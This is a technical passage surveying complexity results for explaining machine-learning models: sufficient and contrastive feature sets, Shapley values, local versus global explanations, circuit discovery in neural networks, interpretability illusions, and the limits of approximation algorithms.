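Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ in [½, 1). PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of the possible certificates are valid, and NP^PP contains the problems solvable in NP with an oracle for PP. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing values for some variables so that most settings of the others satisfy a formula. An explanation can only select which of the given values to keep, so the construction includes two copies of each variable whose value must be chosen, one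 set to 0 and the other to 1. Keeping one of the copies then amounts to choosing a value. If a pair of copies disagrees, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so only settings in which the copies agree can raise the probability above one half.

Much of this difficulty comes from probabilities extremely close to δ. About 3,000 samples are enough to tell a 95% probability from a 90% one with high confidence. Wäldchen and colleagues also studied a version of the problem that only requires telling sets that reach δ from sets that fall short by a fixed margin. Sampling then makes it feasible to check a given set, but finding the smallest set remains NP-hard because it still requires choosing among the possible sets.

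Decision trees lose an advantage under this definition. Arenas and colleagues proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for a decision tree is NP-hard. Checking one is still easy, because a tree's completions are easy to count.

This happens because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For example, the loan model also approves an applicant with a job, savings and debts. The chance of approval is 5/8 with no features fixed, but 1/4 with only the debts fixed. As a result, a search that discards one feature at a time can stop too early. Suppose a model rejects an input only if exactly two of its three features are 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1), with δ = 0.6. Keeping all three features gives a probability of 1. Discarding any one of them lowers it to 1/2, which is below δ, so the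 search stops with all three. Discarding all three would give 5/8, so the empty set is a valid reason, but the search never reaches it.

#### Realistic inputs

Guaranteeing the answer of a model that tells images of 0 from images of 1 may require fixing many pixels, because the guarantee must hold even when the remaining pixels show part of a cat. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that have to hold only for inputs that a second model, a detector, accepts as realistic. This restriction can make explanations shorter. For example, if everyone with savings also has a job, savings alone become a sufficient reason for the loan approval.

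An explanation that considers only realistic inputs is at least as hard to compute as the corresponding explanation of the detector that recognises them. For example, let a decision tree with one test output the value of a feature z, and let the detector be a neural network that accepts an input as realistic if z is 1 or if the other features satisfy a formula F. For an input with z = 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no realistic input has z = 0, which means that F is unsatisfiable. Checking a reason therefore takes linear time for the tree alone but is coNP-hard with the detector. Realistic explanations can be hard to compute even for simple models, because recognising realistic inputs often takes a more complex model than classifying them.

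Bassan, Eliav and Gur use training to address both the computation needed to find reasons and the problem of unrealistic inputs. Their networks have an extra output that marks a set of features as the reason for the prediction. The network then runs again with the unmarked features replaced, and training penalises it for changing its prediction and for marking many features. These networks produced shorter reasons in less time than searches on ordinary networks did, with similar accuracy. Training encourages these properties but does not guarantee that a given reason is sufficient or as small as possible.

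#### Causal explanations of images

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines explanations by masking some pixels of an image and leaving others visible. A basic causal explanation is a subset-minimal set of pixels that restores the original label when all other pixels are masked. If the set must give that label for every possible value of the other pixels, the definition matches that of a subset-minimal sufficient reason.

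According to Kelly and Chockler, deciding whether a given set of pixels is a causal explanation is coNP-complete. With a single way of masking, one run of the classifier shows whether the set restores the label, so the hard part is confirming that no smaller subset does. Trying to remove one pixel at a time is not enough, because image classifiers can change their answer when more of the image becomes visible. In one example, some pixels from a photo of a ladybug were labeled "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photo changed the label to "newt". The proof of membership in coNP covers a single masking or any short list of maskings. It does not extend to every possible value of the other pixels, because checking a smaller set is then itself coNP-hard.

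The tool ReX ranks pixels by their estimated causal influence and adds them in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. Computing all the types of explanation took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Across three classifiers and three datasets, the sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, compared with 14% for pixels ranked by LIME, a widely used explanation method. ReX does not guarantee that these sets are the smallest possible.

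### Shapley values

Many practitioners use scores instead of sets. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others are random. The Shapley value of feature i, in a model with n features, is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

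where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average effect of fixing feature i if the features become fixed one after another in random order. For the applicant with a job, savings and no debts, the absence of debts gets 5/24, and the job and the savings get 2/24 each.

The three values add up to 3/8, the difference between the output, 1, and the average output, 5/8. Shapley values always add up to this difference, so anyone who had all of them could subtract their sum from the output to get the average output, which is the share of inputs for which the model outputs 1. Computing them exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting completions, which is #P-hard for multilayer perceptrons and even for a single perceptron. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for decision trees.

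Other definitions of v(S) don't generally make Shapley values easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves hardness for neural networks and tree ensembles even when a fixed baseline replaces the random features. Limiting the network's structure sometimes helps. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), exact values can be computed efficiently for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, if width and sparsity are fixed, but the problem remains hard if only depth is fixed. For networks in general, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact values.

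### Whether easy explanations make a model interpretable

Amir and colleagues state a stronger version of Barceló and colleagues' proposal for comparing models. They call a model interpretable if its explanations can be computed efficiently, and uninterpretable if computing them is intractable.

Decision trees are a problem for this version because the same tree fails it if the explanation must be the smallest sufficient reason and passes it if a subset-minimal one will do. A person can also read off a sufficient reason from the path an input takes, but it may contain unnecessary features. In the loan tree that tests debts first, an applicant with debts, a job and savings goes through all three tests, although the job and savings are enough to determine the decision. No tree for this rule has fewer tests. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that optimal trees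 can have such redundancy and gives three polynomial-time algorithms that remove it.

For perceptrons, finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a decision is tractable, but the counting query is not. Even when that set can be found efficiently, it may contain 6,000 of 10,000 features, too many for a person to take in. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed for a computation grow with input size, while a person's difficulty with an explanation depends more on its length and on what the features mean. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the chosen queries, so it is safer to read their results as describing how hard particular explanations are to compute.

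### Whether users need the smallest reason

Small reasons are preferred because they are easier to read and rule out more about how the model could behave, since fewer fixed features have to determine the output. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites studies in which sufficient and contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's decisions better than additive scores did. Anchors, one of the methods used in these studies, finds its reasons by heuristic search. Such studies support giving people short reasons, but they don't show a benefit from proving that no shorter reason exists.

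As with circuits, a subset-minimal reason need not be short. Suppose a model outputs 1 when feature 100 is 1 or when features 1 to 99 are all 1. An input of all ones then has two subset-minimal reasons, one with a single feature and one with 99. A search that starts by discarding feature 100 returns the longer one. Repeating the search with the features in a different order takes little compute and may find a shorter reason.

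The smallest reason for a label can also reveal little about why the classifier was confident in it. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a classifier labelled a photo "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels restored the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Restoring the original confidence took 82% of the image.

People who want a different decision need a contrastive reason, but the number of features is a poor measure of the effort they face, since paying off a debt and correcting an address both count as one change. If each change is given its own level of effort, the problem stays easy for decision trees but becomes harder for perceptrons. The method for decision trees works from the leaves upwards, recording at each test the fewest changes that lead to a different decision, and it can add up effort instead. For a perceptron, finding the set of changes that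 lowers the sum far enough with the least total effort is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when the numbers are large.

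## Explaining one decision versus explaining the whole model

Finding a small circuit that is faithful on one input (a local query) is NP-complete, while finding one that is faithful on every input (a global query) is harder, at Sigma-2-complete. This is unsurprising, since an explanation of the whole model has to cover every decision it makes. For input features, the order can reverse. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that for neural networks and decision trees, the smallest set of features that determines every decision is easier to find than the smallest set that determines a single one. For a perceptron with no hidden layer, the global query is harder.

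A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input, so any two inputs that agree on these features get the same output. The table compares queries about one input with queries about all inputs. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that their branches can merge.

| Query | Diagram, one input | Diagram, all inputs | Network, one input | Network, all inputs | Perceptron, one input | Perceptron, all inputs |
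|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest one | NP-complete | polynomial | Sigma-2-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Is a feature redundant? | coNP-complete | polynomial | Pi-2-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
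| Is a feature necessary? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |

A feature is redundant for an input if no subset-minimal sufficient reason contains it, and necessary if every sufficient reason does. It is globally redundant or globally necessary if this holds for every input. Pi-2 consists of the complements of Sigma-2 problems, which have the form "for every x, is there a y such that a checkable condition holds?"

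Perceptrons lose most of their advantage over deeper networks when the query is global. In four of the five rows, both fall into the same complexity class.

### Why there is only one smallest global set

In the rule "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)", x₁ determines whether the output copies x₂ or x₃. The input (1, 1, 1) has two smallest sufficient reasons. The set {x₁, x₂} is enough because x₁ = 1 makes the output copy x₂, which is 1. The set {x₂, x₃} is enough because both are 1, so the output is 1 whichever one it copies.

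Globally, all three features are needed, as three pairs of inputs show:

- (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) differ only in x₁.
- (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) differ only in x₂.
- (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) differ only in x₃.

In each pair, the first input gives 1 and the second gives 0. The inputs in the first pair differ only in x₁, so no set of features that omits x₁ is a global sufficient reason. The other pairs rule out sets that omit x₂ or x₃.

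A global sufficient reason must contain every feature that can change the output by itself on some input. Together, these features are also sufficient. If two inputs agree on all of them, we can turn one input into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time, and none of these changes affects the output. There is therefore a single smallest global sufficient reason, and every other one contains it.

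The smallest set of features that determines all of a model's decisions contains exactly the features that can change a decision on their own, so finding it doesn't require a search among possible sets. To refute the claim that k features are enough, it suffices to list k + 1 features and, for each, a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions. Checking the list takes 2(k + 1) runs of the model, so deciding whether k features are enough is in coNP. Given a procedure that checks whether a set is sufficient, one can find the smallest set by starting with all the features and testing once, in any order, whether each can be removed. For a decision tree, each test takes polynomial time, because a set is insufficient exactly when inputs that agree on it can reach two leaves with different decisions.

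Local queries have no such shortcut. If a model takes a majority vote over 21 features and all of them are 1, any 11 features form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 smallest sufficient reasons.

The global query is still coNP-hard for neural networks. The opening section's proof for a single input also applies here, because it concerns the empty set, which is a sufficient reason for one input exactly when it is a sufficient reason for every input.

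For perceptrons, the local query is easy because the input determines how much each feature contributes to the sum. Without a particular input, it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever matters. In step(3a + 5b + 9c + z − 13), z matters only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 12, as 3 and 9 do. If the 13 were an 11, some of them would have to add up to 10, which is impossible, so z could be dropped. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use it in their hardness proof.

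They also prove a duality between global and local explanations. Every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason for every input, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest global sufficient reason. For the selector rule on (1, 1, 1), the subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, so a set that shares a feature with each must contain x₂ and either x₁ or x₃. But {x₁} and {x₃} are each contrastive reasons for other inputs, so a global sufficient reason must contain all three features.

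The same thing happens in every model that allows all combinations of features. If changing several features together flips the output, changing them one at a time must flip it at some step, so one of them is a contrastive reason by itself for some input. This conflicts with the paper's example, which supposes that a model's contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and gives {2, 4} as the smallest global sufficient reason. But {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} would work equally well, so no model that allows all combinations of features can have exactly these subset-minimal contrastive reasons.

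### Circuits and missing combinations

Circuits are not unique in this way. In the small AND network from the opening section, {p} and {q, r} are both faithful on all four inputs but share no hidden neurons. Removing p alone or q alone never changes the output, but removing both does. This can't happen with features. If neither of two features can ever change the output alone, changing both can't either, because they can be changed one at a time and the input in between is also valid. Because different circuits can be faithful, finding a small globally faithful one still requires a search among possible circuits.

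Uniqueness can also fail for features if some combinations never occur. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example with two features where only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are possible and they require different outputs, so either feature alone is enough to determine the output. The argument for uniqueness fails here because changing one feature at a time would pass through (0, 1) or (1, 0), which are not valid inputs.

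The complexity depends on how the valid inputs are specified. If every combination is valid and a logic circuit computes the output, deciding whether k features are enough is coNP-complete. If the valid inputs are rows in a table, the problem is NP-complete. If another logic circuit defines the valid inputs, Simas proves that the problem is Sigma-2-complete, the same class as the global query for neural circuits.

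The proof encodes a problem of the form "does some z exist such that a formula holds for all x". Each bit of z has two blocks of features, one for each value. Pairs of inputs with different outputs force any valid selection to keep at least one whole block for each bit, and the size limit allows no more. The selected blocks therefore specify z, and other pairs of inputs test whether the formula holds for every x. Restricting explanations to realistic inputs can make them shorter, but finding them can then require the search that uniqueness had made unnecessary.

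Simas measured the effect on a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits. Each image consists of 16 blocks with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out images, the smallest set of blocks that preserves every prediction has 11 blocks, and five different sets of that size work. If all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations are valid, the smallest set is unique and has 15 blocks. For each of the four blocks that this set adds to the selected 11-block set, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions. Many of the added combinations don't look like handwriting, so 15 blocks may be more than a user needs.

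### Allowing some errors

A global sufficient reason that has to hold without exception may contain nearly every feature. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues relax this requirement. They draw an input at random, keep some of its features, redraw the others and measure how often the output stays the same. A set of features qualifies if this frequency, averaged over all inputs, is at least a chosen threshold δ. The table gives this average for the selector rule when each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

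| Features kept | Average chance of the same output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1/2 |
| x₂ or x₃ | 5/8 |
| any two | 3/4 |
| all three | 1 |

At δ = 3/4, any two features are enough, so the smallest set is no longer unique. Keeping more features still never lowers the average agreement. If the output is 1 with probability p given the features kept, the original and redrawn outputs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Keeping another feature splits the inputs into groups whose values of p average to the old value. Because the curve p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards, the average agreement cannot be lower than before.

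Because of this property, called monotonicity, discarding features one at a time always ends in a subset-minimal global reason. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, it also takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, because the averages can be computed from the model's outputs on the dataset's rows.

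Finding the smallest global reason is harder, but contrastive reasons have another useful property when the features are independent. The average chance of flipping the output is submodular, which means that each added feature contributes less as the set grows. In the selector rule, redrawing x₁ alone flips the output a quarter of the time, but adding x₁ to a set that already contains x₂ and x₃ doesn't change the chance of a flip.

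Submodularity limits how large a set a greedy search can return if it always adds the feature with the largest effect. If the smallest solution has k features, adding all of them would close the remaining gap to δ, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so the gap shrinks quickly. Bassan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the resulting set's size to the smallest possible size is at most proportional to ln |D|, where |D| is the number of rows in the dataset. For a fixed dataset, this bound doesn't depend on the size of the model.

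For sufficient reasons, the average is supermodular, meaning that features contribute more as the set grows. In the selector rule, keeping x₁ adds nothing at first, 1/8 once x₂ is kept, and 1/4 once x₂ and x₃ are both kept. A greedy search can overlook features like x₁, so the guarantee has an extra term that depends on how much the features' contributions change. The guarantee is still constant for a fixed dataset.

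The independence assumption limits both guarantees. If the features in a dataset are exactly independent, every combination of their values must occur. With 20 features that each take two values, this requires at least 2²⁰ rows, about a million. The natural logarithm of that number is about 14, hardly better than the factor of at most 20 from keeping every feature. For sufficient reasons that must hold on every row, Simas gives a logarithmic guarantee without assuming independence. For each pair of rows with different outputs, the set must include at least one feature on which they differ. A greedy search repeatedly adds the feature that separates the most remaining pairs. On the digit classifier, it found a set of 11 features, the minimum possible.

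These results don't help with local explanations, which don't average over inputs. Keeping a feature at its value in one input can make the original output less likely, as with debts in the loan example. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a subset-minimal local reason for a neural network on a dataset. Nor can one guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest, even if the dataset has a single row. With one row, each feature outside the set has only one possible replacement value, so a set either preserves the output or fails completely, which gives a greedy search no sign of whether it is getting closer.

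The efficient global results also apply only to a fixed dataset, so the explanations may not hold for other inputs. If one feature has a different value in every row, that feature alone is a global sufficient reason for the dataset, even if the model never uses it.

### Why explanations fail outside the test data

The same limitation bears on Adolfi and colleagues' suggestion that the complexity gap partly explains interpretability illusions. They argue that practical searches run in polynomial time, so these searches probably can't solve the hard queries, such as finding globally faithful circuits, and instead find circuits with weaker properties.

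These illusions can occur even when the global query is easy, which suggests that the complexity gap is not their main cause. Simas's digit classifier is an example, though it concerns features instead of circuits. The model is a decision tree, for which the global query takes polynomial time. Simas tried every possible set of blocks on the held-out images, but the 11-block explanation still fails on other inputs. More computing power would not have helped, because the held-out images contained no pair that showed the missing blocks were needed. Minimising the set contributed to the failure by discarding every block that those images did not require.

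An explanation may fail simply because the distribution of inputs changes. A method chooses an explanation that works on one set of inputs, but the model's output on other inputs can depend on parts that the explanation leaves out.

This also fits the study that Adolfi and colleagues cite for these illusions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes how Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to match brackets and then simplified the representations that control attention. Reducing these to four dimensions preserved nearly all predictions on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. The simplification used singular value decomposition, which runs in polynomial time, so it required no intractable search.

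There is similar evidence for circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of the same task by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three language models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. One task was to recall which object was in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

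Changing the dataset can fix such a failure without a more powerful search. A circuit found in Llama-3.1-8B using addition problems scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task. When Rai and colleagues ran the same method on an equal mixture of both tasks, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Both circuits contained 5% of the model's connections. The mixed circuit mostly combined connections from the circuits found on each task separately, so its high scores do not show that the model used a single mechanism for both tasks.

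Resampling the dataset can also help circuits work on new data. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ran existing circuit searches on many random subsets of a dataset and kept only the components that the searches selected consistently. This improved the circuits' accuracy by up to 56% on image datasets that differed from the original. The method guarantees only that the same components would be selected after a limited number of changes to the dataset, so the improvement on new images is an experimental result. But it suggests that some failures depend on which examples happened to be in the dataset, and that running an ordinary search repeatedly on random subsets can avoid them.

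Complexity better explains why such failures are hard to rule out. A circuit can pass every available test, but checking it on all inputs is coNP-complete. A computer with unlimited computing power could do this check and search for the smallest circuit that passes, but that circuit might be large if the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. The circuit would also have to reproduce the model's behaviour on meaningless text.

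Researchers can instead test an explanation on new inputs chosen to challenge it. *Position* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, recommends inputs on which the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. For the box task, researchers could ask about objects in positions absent from the discovery data. Such tests matter because the effects of ablation on familiar inputs correlate only weakly with its effects on inputs from a different distribution, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).

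## How far approximation helps

For global feature sets on a fixed dataset, a fast greedy search finds a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. A similar guarantee would be useful for circuits, since someone who wants a short description of a behaviour can usually accept one that is 10% too long. Adolfi and colleagues list the smallest sufficient circuit as impossible to approximate in every sense they consider. The senses differ widely in strength, and some of the proofs establish less than the list suggests.

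### Three guarantees about size

Suppose the smallest sufficient circuit has 1,000 neurons. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time could come close to it in several ways:

- Within a fixed number of neurons: with a limit of 10, the algorithm returns at most 1,010 neurons. If the smallest circuit had a million neurons, it would still be allowed only 10 extra.
- Within a constant factor: with a factor of 2, it returns at most 2,000 neurons.
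- Arbitrarily close at rising cost: the user picks any margin, such as 10% or 1%, and gets a circuit within it. The running time is polynomial for each margin but may rise steeply as the margin shrinks, for example from n¹⁰ to n¹⁰⁰. This is a polynomial-time approximation scheme.

The table lists the main negative results.

| Query | Guarantee excluded | Unless | Problem used in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
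| Sufficient circuit | fixed number of neurons | P = NP | Clique |
| Sufficient circuit | approximation scheme | P = NP | Vertex Cover |
| Necessary circuit | any constant factor | P = NP | Hitting Set |
| Sufficient reason | any constant factor | FPT = W[1] | Dominating Set |
| Probabilistic sufficient reason | almost any factor | P = NP | SAT |

FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, which can be solved in time that may grow very quickly with one chosen parameter but is polynomial in the input size. Theorists believe that FPT ≠ W[1], a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

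The first result, from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, rules out approximating the smallest circuit to within d neurons. They combine d + 1 copies of part of the network built from a graph, so that a circuit within d neurons of the smallest in the large network reveals a smallest circuit in the original.

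A simple way to get this effect is to replace each vertex neuron with a chain of d + 1 neurons, each copying the one before. Each extra vertex then adds d + 1 neurons to the circuit, which is more than the permitted error. In the four-vertex graph with d = 10, the triangle's circuit has 3 × 11 + 3 + 2 = 38 neurons, and any circuit that uses all four vertices has at least 49. An algorithm that always came within 10 neurons of the smallest circuit size would have to return a triangle's circuit, so it would solve Clique.

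### From Vertex Cover to circuits

Finding a smallest vertex cover, a set of vertices that includes an endpoint of every edge, has no approximation scheme unless P = NP, even on graphs where the number of edges per vertex stays below a fixed limit. Adolfi and colleagues transfer this result to circuits with a network of five layers:

- The input neuron has activation 1.
- Each vertex has a NOT gate that receives the input, so its activation is 0.
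- Each edge has an AND gate that receives its two endpoints, so its activation is also 0.
- Each edge also has a NOT gate that receives its AND gate, so its activation is 1.
- The output neuron is an AND gate over all these last gates, so the output is 1.

A faithful circuit needs every edge's NOT gate. According to the proof, it also needs every edge's AND gate and at least one vertex neuron feeding each AND gate. The vertices it keeps therefore form a vertex cover. If the graph has E edges and its smallest vertex cover has v vertices, the smallest circuit has 2E + v + 2 neurons. In the four-vertex graph, {a, c} covers all four edges, so the smallest circuit has 12 of the network's 14 neurons.

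The proof requires every kept neuron to receive input from another kept neuron. The definition of a circuit does not include this rule, but the result holds if it is added. Under plain zero-ablation, a NOT gate whose input is missing still has activation 1 because of its bias. The input neuron, the output neuron and the four edge NOT gates then form a faithful circuit of 6 neurons, which anyone can find without looking for a cover. Adolfi and colleagues describe sufficient circuits as connected end to end, but a single path from input to output is enough to satisfy that description.

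With the rule in place, each unnecessary neuron in a circuit corresponds to at most one unnecessary vertex in the cover. This alone does not rule out an approximation scheme, because the circuit can be much larger than the cover. In a star with one central vertex joined to 1,000 others, the centre alone covers every edge, so the smallest circuit has 2,003 neurons. A circuit within 1% of that size could have 20 extra neurons, and the corresponding cover could have 21 vertices instead of one.

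Limiting the number of edges per vertex solves this problem. If no vertex has more than three edges, a cover of v vertices covers at most 3v edges. The smallest circuit then has at most 6v + v + 2 neurons, which is no more than 9v. A circuit within 1% of the smallest therefore gives a cover within 9% of the smallest, and an approximation scheme for circuits would give one for vertex covers.

The network must be changed for circuits that have to be faithful on every input, because on input 0 the full network outputs 0 but a circuit with only one endpoint per edge would output 1. Adolfi and colleagues add a "bowtie" to the graph, which is an edge whose two endpoints each have many other neighbours. Any small cover must include both endpoints, so the AND gate between them is active on input 0 and the circuit outputs 0. This version also needs the added rule.

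### A factor of two for free

The same network does not rule out a constant-factor approximation. In a graph where every vertex has an edge, there are at most 2E vertices, so the whole network has at most 4E + 2 neurons. The smallest circuit has more than 2E + 2, so an algorithm that always returned the whole network would be within a factor of 2 of the optimum on these instances. Every circuit must contain so many neurons that using a bad cover instead of a good one less than doubles its size.

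Longer chains can remove this limitation if we keep the rule about inputs. The reduction now starts from Hitting Set instead of Vertex Cover. Each element gets a NOT gate with a chain of copying neurons before it, and each set gets an AND gate and a NOT gate. If each chain is longer than the compulsory part of the circuit, the circuit's size depends mainly on how many elements it uses. A circuit within a factor c of the smallest then gives a hitting set within a factor 2c of the smallest. Hitting Set has no constant-factor algorithm unless P = NP, so neither does this version of the circuit query. Under plain zero-ablation, this network has the same flaw as the Vertex Cover network, so it doesn't show whether approximation is hard in that case.

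Adolfi and colleagues use the letter c for a fixed number of neurons in their main text and for a constant factor in their appendix. Their summary can therefore seem to rule out constant-factor approximation for sufficient circuits, but their proofs do not.

### Necessary circuits and sufficient reasons

The reduction from Hitting Set to necessary circuits, described earlier, has no compulsory neurons, so a hitting set of k elements corresponds to a necessary circuit of exactly k neurons. Any approximation factor therefore carries over unchanged. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a necessary circuit within 10 times the smallest size, or within any other constant factor.

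In their proof about sufficient reasons, Adolfi and colleagues use nearly the same network as in their patching proof. It outputs 1 when every vertex's AND gate is off, and the input to explain is all zeros. Fixing a vertex's feature at 0 keeps its gate and its neighbours' gates off, so a set of features guarantees an output of 1 exactly when its vertices form a dominating set.

Solution sizes again match exactly, so a constant-factor approximation algorithm for sufficient reasons would give one for Dominating Set. Adolfi and colleagues cite a theorem that such an algorithm for Dominating Set would imply FPT = W[1]. The weaker assumption P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a constant-factor algorithm for sufficient reasons, because the same network construction works for Hitting Set, with one feature per element and one AND gate per set.

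Wäldchen and colleagues prove a much stronger limit for probabilistic sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that, when held fixed, preserve the output with probability at least δ. Returning all d features is always within a factor of d of the smallest such set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α above zero. For large inputs, this rules out any polynomial-time guarantee substantially better than returning every feature.

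The proof constructs a classifier whose smallest reason is short if a formula F is satisfiable and very long if it is not. The classifier outputs 1 if F is true or if a long list of extra features are all 1, and the input to explain is all ones. Each variable of F is the AND of several features, so it is almost always false when those features are random and true when they are all fixed at 1. Choosing which features to fix is therefore equivalent to choosing an assignment for F.

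Suppose F has 10 variables, each the AND of 7 features, and the list has 1,000,002 extra features. If F is satisfiable, fixing at most 70 features gives the right output with a probability above 90%. If F is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 only when every extra feature is 1. Each extra feature left random halves the probability, so even a 50% chance requires fixing more than a million features. An algorithm that could tell whether 70 features are enough or more than a million are needed would solve SAT. Making the list longer widens the gap.

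Similar limits on approximation hold for decision trees. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) proves this under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

### Being right most of the time

Another option is to accept an algorithm that sometimes fails. Adolfi and colleagues consider three kinds:

- It always runs in polynomial time and is right on all but a small number of inputs.
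- It always runs in polynomial time and uses random choices, and on every input it is right with high probability.
- It is always right, and runs in polynomial time with high probability.

They state that none of their hard queries has an algorithm of any of these kinds. The proof is a one-sentence sketch that refers to *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (Wareham, 2022), a paper about designing teams of robots. Wareham's results assume some combination of two widely believed conjectures, P ≠ NP and P = BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that the second kind of algorithm can solve.

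Suppose a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could answer an NP-hard query correctly with high probability on every input, including the networks built for hardness proofs. Every problem in NP would then be in BPP, and if P = BPP, then P = NP. The same argument covers algorithms that are always right but occasionally slow, because they can be stopped after a time limit and made to guess. If P = BPP and P ≠ NP, as conjectured, random restarts therefore cannot give a polynomial-time search for such circuits a high chance of success on every network.

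The first kind has no such requirement, because it may fail completely on some inputs. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) reviews the known limits on how few those inputs can be. If a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem made at most polynomially many errors among the inputs of each length, P would equal NP. An algorithm that made somewhat more errors, a quasi-polynomial number such as n^(log n), would also have consequences that theorists consider very unlikely, including much faster algorithms for every problem in NP. The same limits apply to algorithms that answer "don't know" instead of making mistakes.

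These results limit the number of errors an algorithm can make, but not its error rate. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 bits, or about 10³⁰¹. An algorithm that was wrong on 2⁵⁰⁰ of them, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, would far exceed any polynomial limit on errors. But it would be wrong on a random input with a probability of only about 3 in 10¹⁵¹. The theorems do not rule out an algorithm with this error rate.

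Hemaspaandra and Williams describe NP-complete problems for which such algorithms exist. Any NP-complete problem can be turned into one by adding a long string of ones to each instance, so that a 100-bit instance becomes 10,102 bits long. The padded problem is still NP-complete, since removing the ones recovers the original instance. But at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰¹⁰² strings of that length have the right form, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is almost never wrong.

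This example also shows why an algorithm with a low error rate over all inputs may be useless. The one here is wrong on every instance whose answer is "yes", and those could be the only ones that matter. Conversely, Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that an algorithm can fail on almost all inputs and still be useful, as SAT solvers are on industrial formulas. Trained networks are likewise a small and unusual part of all possible networks. Adolfi and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that people underestimate the limits on heuristics, but its theorems do not bound how often a circuit search fails on trained networks. Such a bound would require assumptions about which networks are likely to occur.

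### Approximating the output instead

All the guarantees about circuit size require the circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly. Experimenters usually fix the size instead and accept a circuit whose output is close to the network's. Adolfi and colleagues leave this kind of approximation for future work.

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard in the worst case even if the circuit's output may differ from the network's by some margin. We can replace the final step of the network for Clique with the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − T + ½))), where s is the number of active edge neurons and T is the number of edges in the clique we are looking for. A circuit with T active edge neurons then has an output above 0.9999, and one with T − 1 has an output below 0.0001. Even with an allowed difference of 0.99, the circuit needs T active edge neurons, so finding the smallest is still as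 hard as Clique.

The argument also works without the steep curve. If the output is the share of edge neurons that are active, a suitable margin again requires at least T of them to be active. Finding the best output for a fixed size is no easier, because it means choosing the k vertices with the most edges among them. An algorithm that always did this could also be used to decide whether the graph has a clique of size k.

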